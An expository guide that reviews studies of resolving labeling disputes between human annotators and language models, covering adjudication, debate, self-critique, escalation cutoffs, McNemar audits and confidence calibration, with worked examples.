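*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compares voting with discussion on the same kind of retinal photographs. Three retina specialists graded them independently, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus grade. The majority vote agreed closely with the consensus, scoring 0.91 on weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. But the vote identified only 88.1% of the cases that the specialists graded as moderate or worse after discussion.

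Missing one case in eight is serious for a screening program, and it is hard to tell from the high kappa that this happened. But the study can't show that the consensus was right about those cases, because the consensus served as the reference. If one persuasive specialist talked the other two into a wrong grade, the study would count the vote as wrong.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg et al., 2018) tested discussion on questions with known answers. Crowd workers had to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. The official rules are counterintuitive, since a national official counts as living in her country but a city official doesn't count as living in her city. Workers who had given opposite answers to one of 23 hard questions discussed it in a chat window. A comparison group only read a written argument for the other answer and could then reconsider.

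Discussion raised the workers' average accuracy by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 for reading an argument. But it took 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 for reading. At that rate, discussing 200 disputes would take 12.5 hours.

In a second task, workers had to find the one word in a list of about 7 to 10 that fitted some clues and avoided others. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The gain is very large, but the evidence is thin because the test had only twelve workers, seven questions and no comparison group. Workers could discuss the same question with several partners, and they earned a bonus for ending on the right answer.

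These gains are much larger than the ones models got from discussion. Part of the difference may come from how the workers were selected and trained. For the task about where people lived, Chen and colleagues admitted only workers who answered every test question on the rules correctly, and they trained them to recognize a good justification. The arguments also seem to have contributed. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed 79% of the changed answers on that task to a persuasive argument and another 18% to a worker learning the rules.

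A worker in a discussion also learns that somebody disagrees, which might be enough to make them check their answer more carefully. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues separated the two effects on the same kind of question. Some workers discussed their disagreement in small groups, others saw only how the group had voted, and others only reconsidered their answers. Only discussion produced a detectable improvement in F1. The two comparison groups started with 26 and 24 people, so the study may have missed a small effect of seeing the votes. The scores also leave out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable", which may make discussion look more effective than it was by removing some of the hardest cases.

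### Disputes between models, judged by people

A direct test of human against model adjudication would give a person and a model the same disputes under the same conditions, then check their verdicts against a reference that neither had helped to set. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. The study compared Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch also studied, with GPT-6 Astra. One member of the research team then judged the items on which the two models disagreed, without seeing the benchmark's label or either model's verdict. The adjudicator could use reference works, calculators and code, but no AI assistant.

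| Test | Disputes | GPT-6 upheld | Jev upheld | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (hard questions with a correct answer) | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| RewardBench (which answer is better) | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| HaluEval (whether evidence supports an answer) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

On JudgeBench, GPT-6's label matched 57 of the adjudicator's 58 clear verdicts. This was the most useful result of the adjudication, because it showed that always taking GPT-6's label would have settled the disputes almost as well. A team that finds a pattern like this in its first 30 or 40 disputes can use the better labeler's answer by default and assign its human reviewers to other work.

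The original plan was for a second person to judge all the items, but Claude Fable 5.1 did so instead, with the same materials as the human adjudicator and the same information hidden. The set also included items that both models had got wrong according to the benchmark, plus 20 controls. Claude and the human adjudicator reached the same verdict on 93% of the HaluEval items, 84% of the JudgeBench items and 58% of the RewardBench items. One author decided the 39 items on which they differed, and the table includes those decisions.

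A model and the author adjudicated the same disputes, but Li and colleagues report only how often the two agreed, not how often the author sided with each side. A tally of the author's 39 decisions would be more informative, though still imperfect, because the author had already seen the overall results. The agreement rates suggest that a strong model could replace the human adjudicator on questions of evidence with little change in the verdicts, but that doing so on questions of which answer is better would change many of them.

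In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five models labeled 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI assistant, choosing from 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". An education researcher who had not taken part in the labeling then compared pairs of code sets for the same message, without knowing which person or model had produced each set.

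The expert preferred the human codes only slightly more often than the model's, in 265 comparisons (51.5%) against 250 (48.5%). The usual check would have favored the human codes more clearly, because Jaccard similarity (the number of codes two labelers share divided by the number that either one used) averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model.

That near tie depends on which models were included. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 58.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37.3% of the time. The results also differed widely between codes. The expert endorsed "Tiered Scaffolding", which involves adapting work for students at different levels, 86% of the time when only the human coders had applied it and 27% of the time when only a model had. For "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the figures were 23% for the human coders and 65% for models.

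### When the people are wrong

The human coders in that study agreed with one another fairly often about "Entire Lesson Planning", but the expert endorsed the code in 32% of the cases where only a person had applied it, compared with 56% of those where only a model had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared a habit of applying some codes too sparingly, so shared errors are not limited to models. The evidence for any one code is weak because the study relied on a single expert, and another might have sided with the coders. Half of the codes also had 18 or fewer contested comparisons.

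Checks of published human labels also find many errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, adjudicators reviewed 26 HaluEval items that both models had got wrong according to the published labels, and decided that the models were right on 24.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) found a more even split with older models. They combined the verdicts of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two smaller models on whether one text was consistent with another. Two of the researchers then judged the items where the combined verdict differed from the dataset's label, without seeing the verdict or the label. The published rates imply that they sided with the models on about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. In disputes where the models were more than 95% confident, the dataset's label was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

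Even these two experts initially agreed on only 75.7% of the items they both judged (kappa 0.49), rising to 93.2% after they discussed their differences. A single expert's verdict is therefore much less reliable than one might expect, though agreement after discussion doesn't prove that the final labels were right.

Untrained crowd workers did far worse. Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited people with minimal qualifications and had three of them label each of 400 items. The workers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.07. Nahum and colleagues estimate that human labels cost 100 to 1,000 times more than model labels, so it makes no sense to pay for adjudicators who barely agree with one another. The workers in *Cicero* came from the same online marketplace, so training and screening seem to matter more than where workers are recruited.

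### Anchoring on the models' reasons

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own view tend to favor it, which psychologists call anchoring. A fluent explanation from a model could strengthen this effect. It could also help the adjudicator notice a decisive sentence they would otherwise miss, so hiding the explanation has a drawback.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries of news articles for hallucinations, meaning content that the article doesn't support. Two of the researchers then adjudicated 141 cases in which at least one model had disagreed with the dataset's label. They saw that label, both models' reasons and the exact words each model had flagged.

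When both models opposed the dataset's label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons may have swayed the adjudicators. Nobody judged the same cases without the reasons, so it is impossible to tell how many of those 70 decisions came from better evidence and how many from persuasion. The blind experts in Nahum and colleagues' study sided with the models less often, but they judged different models on different data.

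The two models disagreed with each other in 57 of the 141 cases, and the published percentages imply that the final label was "hallucinated" in 51 of these. Always choosing "hallucinated" when the models disagreed would therefore have matched the adjudicators 89% of the time. The model that reported a problem may usually have been right. But it could also quote the words it objected to, while the other model had nothing comparable to quote, and adjudicators may find it hard to dismiss a highlighted phrase.

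The tie-breaking rule was also odd. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after talking, the majority of five labels decided the case, and two of those labels came from the models whose disagreement was being settled.

In a safer procedure, the adjudicator records a label before seeing the models' labels and reasons, then sees them and can change the answer. If the team keeps both answers, it can calculate the adjudicator's beneficial and harmful revision rates on items with a trusted reference label, just as it would for a model. The team should keep showing the reasons if they mostly help the adjudicator correct mistakes, and use only the first label if they mostly lead the adjudicator to abandon right answers.

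### Rewriting the instructions or keeping both labels

Some disputes have no clear winner. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 36 of the 183 final verdicts (20%) were that both answers were acceptable, that neither was, or that the adjudicator couldn't tell. Without those options, the adjudicator would have had to pick a winner, and that choice would have entered the dataset as fact.

Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers why they thought their group had disagreed, and compared the reasons with whether the group reached agreement. Besides answering the questions about where people lived, the workers had judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. The researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of agreement were about 88% lower when everyone in a group said the answer was a matter of taste than when nobody did. They were about 77% lower when everyone blamed a vague definition, and about the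 same when everyone blamed contradictory evidence in the text.

After allowing for these reasons, disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes about where somebody had lived. This is a reason to sort disputes by cause rather than call a whole task subjective. Asking the adjudicator for a cause along with each verdict takes only a few seconds.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes missing context, which a team can sometimes supply, from disagreement between the judges. For disagreement caused by an unclear task, it cites earlier work that added reference examples or used uncertain judgments to find the unclear guidelines. Discussion can bring people with different perspectives closer together, but neither side is necessarily wrong.

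The post about cinema talkers is a good candidate for new instructions, because the labelers may differ only on whether a group counts as a particular person. An adjudicator who picks a label would then be setting a rule on that question, and another adjudicator might set a different one. It would be better to add a sentence to the instructions saying whether groups count, and then have both labelers redo every post it affects. This includes posts on which they agreed, since both may have used the reading that the team has just rejected.

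In other cases, labelers disagree because of how the question is asked. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, considered asking people which of two replies was the more reasonable continuation of a conversation. In a pilot study, people struggled to rank two replies that both made sense, so the researchers instead asked whether each reply was reasonable. Forcing a choice would have produced meaningless disagreements. Teams that collect preference labels can avoid some of these disagreements by allowing ties.

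If adjudicators agree on what the instructions mean and what the text says but still choose different labels, the team should consider keeping both labels. A dataset can record that three of five people found a review sarcastic, and a model can learn from that proportion. In a test set, the team can leave such items out of the accuracy score or accept either label. A moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down, so its policy needs a default for posts on which reasonable people disagree.

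### Choosing which disputes to escalate

Sending every dispute to a person is affordable at 200 items and hopeless at two million. Suppose the best cheap method gives a label that is right with probability *p*, and a person would be right with probability *q*. If a wrong label costs *C* and a human review costs *c*, the review is worth paying for when

(*q* − *p*)*C* > *c*.

Suppose a person is right on 85% of disputes, a review costs $1 and a wrong label costs $5. If the alternative is always taking A's label, which is right on 45% of disputes, the review saves an expected $2, more than it costs. If the alternative is a model judge that is right on 70% of disputes, the review saves only $0.75, less than it costs. With the same judge and a cost of $10 per wrong label, the review would save $1.50 and be worth paying for again. Whether to use a person therefore depends on how accurate the judge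 is, and a team that compares human review only with a coin toss may pay for reviews that save less than they cost.

Ideally, *p* would be estimated for each item rather than averaged, and a model's confidence is the obvious source for that estimate. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was at least 0.9 and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the cutoff, this rule escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of Jev's errors. They didn't test a person in GPT-6's place, but the same pairs would be escalated.

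Their results also show why a cutoff shouldn't be copied from one task to another. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Jev had to escalate nothing on RewardBench, 11% of items on HaluEval and 90% on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues recommend setting the cutoff on about 100 labeled items from the task at hand. For each possible cutoff, a team scores an item +1 if the combined system is right and the fallback alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. With *d* for the average score, *s* for its standard deviation and *n* for the number of items, it then picks the cutoff that escalates the fewest items while satisfying

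*d* − 1.645*s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02.

This keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy within two points. The researchers found that using *d* alone, without the allowance for chance, carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Adding the allowance reduced that risk to about 5%.

Confidence that a model states in words needs more care. In Liu and colleagues' study, human coders agreed with 17% of Claude Opus 4.8's least confident codes and 83% of its most confident ones, so its confidence would sort items well. GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a cutoff at 0.9 would have sent all of its labels to a person. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was almost uninformative between 0.5 and 0.9. These figures measure agreement with the human coders, which Liu and colleagues also show is an imperfect guide to quality.

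Another way to sort disputes is to show each one to the judge in both orders and send it to a person if the verdict changes. The judge in the earlier example gave the same verdict in both orders on 85% of disputes and was right on 74% of those. Out of 200 disputes, it would settle 170, about 125 of them correctly, and the person would get about 25 of the remaining 30 right if they were no harder than the rest. The total would be about 150 right labels, compared with 170 if the person settled every dispute and 90 if the team always took A's label. The team would get three quarters of the possible gain with one hour of human work instead of nearly seven.

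## Checking whether the labels became more accurate

The choice between a critique, a judge and a person depends on how often each is right on disputed items, which a team has to measure. This audit works for any method that revises or replaces labels:

1. Save both labelers' original labels and confidence. Then draw disputed items at random, before anyone looks at the revised labels.
2. Have people label those items from the instructions and the item alone, without the models' labels, reasons or critiques.
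3. Count the labels that revision made right and the labels it made wrong, and test whether the difference could be chance.
4. Run a control of equal cost on the same items, such as a majority vote over repeated labels.
5. Give the same people a random sample of items on which the labelers agreed, mixed in with the disputes.

### Reference labels from people who haven't seen the models' answers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured what happens when people do see the models' answers. Crowd workers applied 20 labels to 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

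The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided set and 19 times in the assisted one. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster.

The task was subjective, so the unaided labels weren't necessarily better. But if the reference labelers in an audit had seen the revised labels, the audit would probably make revision look helpful even if it wasn't.

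Rechecking can introduce a similar bias. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labeled text before seeing any model output, and an expert then reviewed a subset focused on disagreements. If a team rechecks only the items where the person and the model disagree, the model's measured accuracy can rise but cannot fall. Rechecking some agreements as well removes that advantage.

### Counting the changes

Suppose A and B exchange answers on the 200 disputes in the running example, both may revise, and the team keeps A's final label. The audit finds:

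| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 78 | 12 |
| Wrong before revision | 20 | 90 |

Revision corrected 20 of A's 110 wrong labels on the disputes and made 12 of its 90 correct labels wrong, so A is now right on 98 disputes instead of 90. The beneficial revision rate is therefore 18%, and the harmful rate is 13%. Accuracy rises from 45% to 49% on the disputes and from 83.0% to 83.8% on all 1,000 items.

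Before trusting such a table, the team should check that its program read every answer correctly. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model answer a question, revise their answers twice, either through debate or alone, and then vote. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, 82.2% of Ministral 3 8B's final answers in the debates were unreadable, mostly because the model hit the limit before stating an answer. Debate trailed revising alone by 26.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every answer was readable and the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

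Badly formatted first answers can also make revision look more helpful than it is, as may have happened in some of the earlier experiments. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore splits any change in accuracy into a part due to content and parts due to format.

Counting the changes separately for each label also helps. In *LUCID* (2026), a model rated steps of mathematical reasoning, 91.6% of which were sound. At first, its share of "sound" ratings was 7.8 points too low. One round of self-correction cut this shortfall to 0.9 points and raised raw accuracy substantially. But accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3% on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, so the model had mostly become more willing to rate steps "sound".

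### McNemar's test

A net gain of eight labels could be luck. McNemar's test compares two sets of labels for the same items, using only the items that are right in one set and wrong in the other. If *g* is the number of labels gained and *l* the number lost,

statistic = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*) = (20 − 12)² / 32 = 64 / 32 = 2.0.

If revision were equally likely to fix a label or spoil one, a statistic of at least 2.0 would occur about 16% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.16). Significance at the conventional 5% level requires a statistic of at least 3.84. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy on disputes runs from about −1.5 to +9.5 percentage points, so the audit is consistent with either a small loss or a useful gain.

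With the same proportions, the statistic would reach 3.84 at about 385 disputes. A sample of that size would still miss a real effect about half the time, because the counts vary from sample to sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the approximate number of disputes is

*n* = 7.84 × (share of labels gained or lost) / (net gain)² = 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.04² = 784.

If the true gain were two points instead of four and the same share of labels changed, the audit would need four times as many disputes.

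People need to judge only the labels that changed, because labels that stay the same can't affect the test. With two possible labels, that would be about 125 items, or just over four hours of work at two minutes each. Judging all 784 disputes would take a person 26 hours. The team should mix in some unchanged items to keep reviewers from guessing which labels the model revised and to estimate overall accuracy.

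Each item should count only once. In one comparison from Bertalanič and Fortuna, debate was right on 61.7% of 300 answers and solitary revision on 60.0%, with 57 answers on which only one method was right. Those figures imply that debate alone was right on 31 and revision alone on 26, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.597). The 300 answers also came from three runs on the same 100 questions. Repeated runs tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so they provide less evidence than 300 separate questions would.

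Publishing *g* and *l* with the *p*-value is also useful, because readers need these counts to check it. For Llama 3.1 8B on hard math problems, the paper gives *p* = 0.155, but its published shares imply a split of about 20 to 15, for which *p* is about 0.5. Neither value is significant.

### A control of equal cost

The math results for Qwen2.5-7B show why revision needs the equal-cost control described earlier, rather than a comparison with a single first answer:

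| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one answer | 25.6% | 207 |
| One copy, told to work carefully and verify | 43.5% | 630 |
| Ten copies, debate | 58.8% | 18,240 |
| Ten copies, solitary revision | 61.0% | 5,396 |
| Ten copies, shown reasoning about unrelated problems | 63.2% | 13,410 |

Debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer, but reading about unrelated problems worked even better. The other copies' arguments about the problem therefore didn't produce most of the gain. Some of the benefit of revising may have come from having more room to reason, since the original prompt limited the reasoning to four lines.

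Solitary revision did especially well in one case, Ministral on the math problems. A vote among ten copies was right 27.7% of the time on their first answers, 48.3% after two rounds of revising alone, and 20.7% after debate. A vote over thirty first answers would have been a fairer control, because ten first answers and two rounds of revision take thirty calls. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested critique more directly by running its revision procedure with and without the critique stage. Critique improved results in most settings, especially for weaker models, which suggests that the extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit.

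In the running example, suppose a majority vote over three of A's labels gets 96 disputes right. The relevant gain from revision is then two labels, not eight. The team can apply McNemar's test again, this time to the disputes that only revision or only the majority vote got right.

### Sampling the agreed items

After the exchange, A and B agree on 98% of all items, up from 80%, so 180 of the 200 disputes ended in agreement. But A is right on only 98 disputes, so at least 82 of the new agreements are on wrong labels. The error rate among agreed labels therefore rose from 7.5% (60 of 800) to at least 14.5% (142 of 980).

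The results were similar in the experiment with ten copies. On hard multiple-choice questions, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave the same answer after debating, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but the vote was less accurate after debate (60.7%) than after revising alone (66.7%). *JABER* (2026) warns that a quality check can accept a wrong label with high confidence if it treats such matching labels as independent evidence.

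A team should therefore take separate samples of the items on which the labelers agreed from the start and the disputes that ended in agreement. If people check 100 of the original agreements and find 8 errors, the true error rate is probably between 4 and 15%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 24 of the 800 items.

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the original agreements and the accuracy on the disputes, weighted by each group's share of the dataset. With 92.5% accuracy on the agreements (80% of items) and 49% on the disputes (20%), overall accuracy is 0.8 × 92.5 + 0.2 × 49 = 83.8%. An unweighted average over the audited items would be too low if disputes made up more than 20% of the audit.

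### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of labels that are right. A well-calibrated labeler is right on about 70% of the labels to which it gives 70% confidence. The simplest measure is

confidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy.

Suppose A's mean confidence on the disputes was 70% before revision and 90% after it. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 70 − 45 = 25 points to 90 − 49 = 41 points. A's labels became slightly more accurate, but its confidence became much worse calibrated.

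The gap can hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on some items and underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting labels into bins by confidence, then averaging the size of the gap in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (share of labels in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

Suppose that after revision, A gives 95% confidence to 150 disputes and gets 75 right, and gives 75% confidence to the other 50 and gets 23 right. The calibration error is 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 29 = 41 points. This equals the simple gap between average confidence and accuracy because A is overconfident in both bins.

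Confidence also has to be higher for right labels than for wrong ones. If A's confidence were always 41 points too high, the team could subtract 41, but no adjustment will help anyone find the errors if A is equally confident when right and when wrong.

Current models vary widely in accuracy and confidence. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts with their writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was overconfident, with 23% accuracy and 88% confidence. In five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or lower for right answers. With only three texts, the study is weak evidence about other tasks, but it is a good reason to measure each labeler separately.

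The audit should ask for confidence in the same way before and after revision, because the way a team asks can affect the result. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are considerably more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of this overconfidence to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% but calibration error by 13.1%. Token probabilities, where available, may be a better guide. In tests by Yoa and colleagues, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when it was below 0.5.

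Disputes also make it possible to check for overconfidence without reference labels. At most one of two different labels can be right, so the two labelers' accuracies on disputed items can't add up to more than 100%. If both report a mean confidence of 70% on those items, they are overconfident by at least 20 percentage points on average. The check has to use the original labels, because it no longer applies once the labelers agree.

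### Confidence after self-critique

The favorable evidence comes from Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They repeatedly told a model to make its answers unbiased or less toxic. Its performance improved, then leveled off after about one round on multiple-choice questions and after more rounds on free text. The model's uncertainty and calibration error both fell.

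However, uncertainty kept falling after performance had stopped improving, so later rounds only made the model more confident. When the researchers gave it immoral instructions instead, an internal measure of toxicity settled in the toxic direction. Convergence shows that a model has settled on what its instructions ask for, which is useful only if those instructions lead to the right label.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on calibration in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had two small Llama-based models repeatedly critique and revise answers to general knowledge questions. Calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start.

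Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, used a critique that specifically asked the model to reconsider its confidence as well as its answer. These are the results when the models stated their confidence in the answer:

| Model and test | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, simple factual questions | 69.7% → 68.4% | 19.5 → 23.8 |
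| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step factual questions | 65.1% → 62.9% | 22.6 → 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 37.8% → 37.4% | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, simple factual questions | 52.4% → 52.3% | 32.6 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, multi-step factual questions | 58.5% → 57.6% | 26.1 → 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, math | 65.1% → 65.1% | 48.0 → 51.6 |

Calibration got worse in all six cases, and accuracy never improved. Many of the changes are small, and the percentages suggest the multi-step and math tests had only about 230 questions each. When the models rated their uncertainty about the question instead, calibration error fell in three of the six cases, by half a point or less. Over five rounds of self-critique, Llama became less confident, while Qwen became more confident.

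A critique that looks for faults may do better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents estimate whether finished programming work was correct. Compared with an ordinary review, telling them to search for bugs first reduced calibration error from 42 to 30 points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model. The GPT model became no better at distinguishing good work from bad, so its calibration improved because it gave lower estimates overall. The bug search also cost more than twice as much.

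### Confidence in a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that models became more confident as they debated, even though hearing the best case against their position gave them a reason to become less sure. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, when it should have been 50% because the two sides' chances add up to 100%. By the end, both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

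Average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% even when models debated copies of themselves, so differences in ability don't explain the increase. When the prompt also said that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning, confidence began at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. These models were predicting whether the side researchers had assigned them would win, not judging whether a label was right, but a labeler defending its label is in a similar position. The reminder about the odds did eliminate debates in which both sides ended above 75%.

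Among the small models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, the overall confidence gap was wider after debate than after solitary revision in three cases and narrower in three. But in all six cases, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate. For Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, that difference was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after solitary revision. Even before any discussion, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100, so the scores held little information about which answers were right.

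*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that confidence after a debate correlated at 0.69 with confidence before it, but at only 0.10 with correctness. Answers with 90 to 100% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers with 60 to 70% confidence. This fits earlier findings by Kumaran and by Qu and colleagues that stated confidence is a poor guide to which revisions to keep.

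Debate can also correct confident mistakes. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which had two models debate questions about cause and effect, counted 577 cases in which debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Confidence in the agreed answers also rose sharply. Judging the net effect would require subtracting the cases in which debate overturned a confident right answer.

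### What overconfident labels do next

If a team trains a model on A's labels, it may use A's confidence as the target. Let *t* be the target probability for a label and *q* the probability the new model gives it. The usual training loss for a yes/no label is

−*t* log *q* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* = *t*. Training on the revised disputes with a target of 90% therefore teaches the model to be 90% sure of labels that are wrong about half the time. A target of 49% would teach it that these items are close to a coin toss.

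Some teams use confidence to filter training data instead. Suppose the cutoff is 80%, all the agreed labels pass, and the disputed labels pass only after revision. The training set grows from 800 labels, 60 of them wrong, to 1,000 labels, 162 of them wrong. The error rate rises from 7.5% to 16.2%, even though revision made the disputed labels slightly more accurate.

Overconfidence also keeps people from reviewing errors they could correct. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the most common way to combine models and people is to send only low-confidence labels for review. By the earlier figures, the person is right 85% of the time, each wrong label costs $5 and each review costs $1. Reviewing a label that has a 49% chance of being right therefore saves an expected $1.80, more than the review costs. But if the team believes A's stated confidence of 90%, even a free review appears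 to lose money, because the person is right less often than that. The team would skip all 200 reviews and end up with about 72 fewer correct labels.

*Double Triangle Annotation* instead uses agreement between independent models to decide what people review. This works only if agreement is measured on labels saved before any discussion, because discussion can lead all the models to the same wrong answer, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes.

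The team can also use the audit to correct the confidence scores. It groups the audited labels by stated confidence, keeping disputes separate from items on which the labelers always agreed, and replaces each score with its group's measured accuracy. It should do this after the last round of revision, because Huang, Li and colleagues got the lowest calibration error by adjusting confidence at the end. Adjusting it before revision left the error relatively high. In the running example, the team would use about 49% in the review formula for a revised dispute with a stated confidence of 90%.
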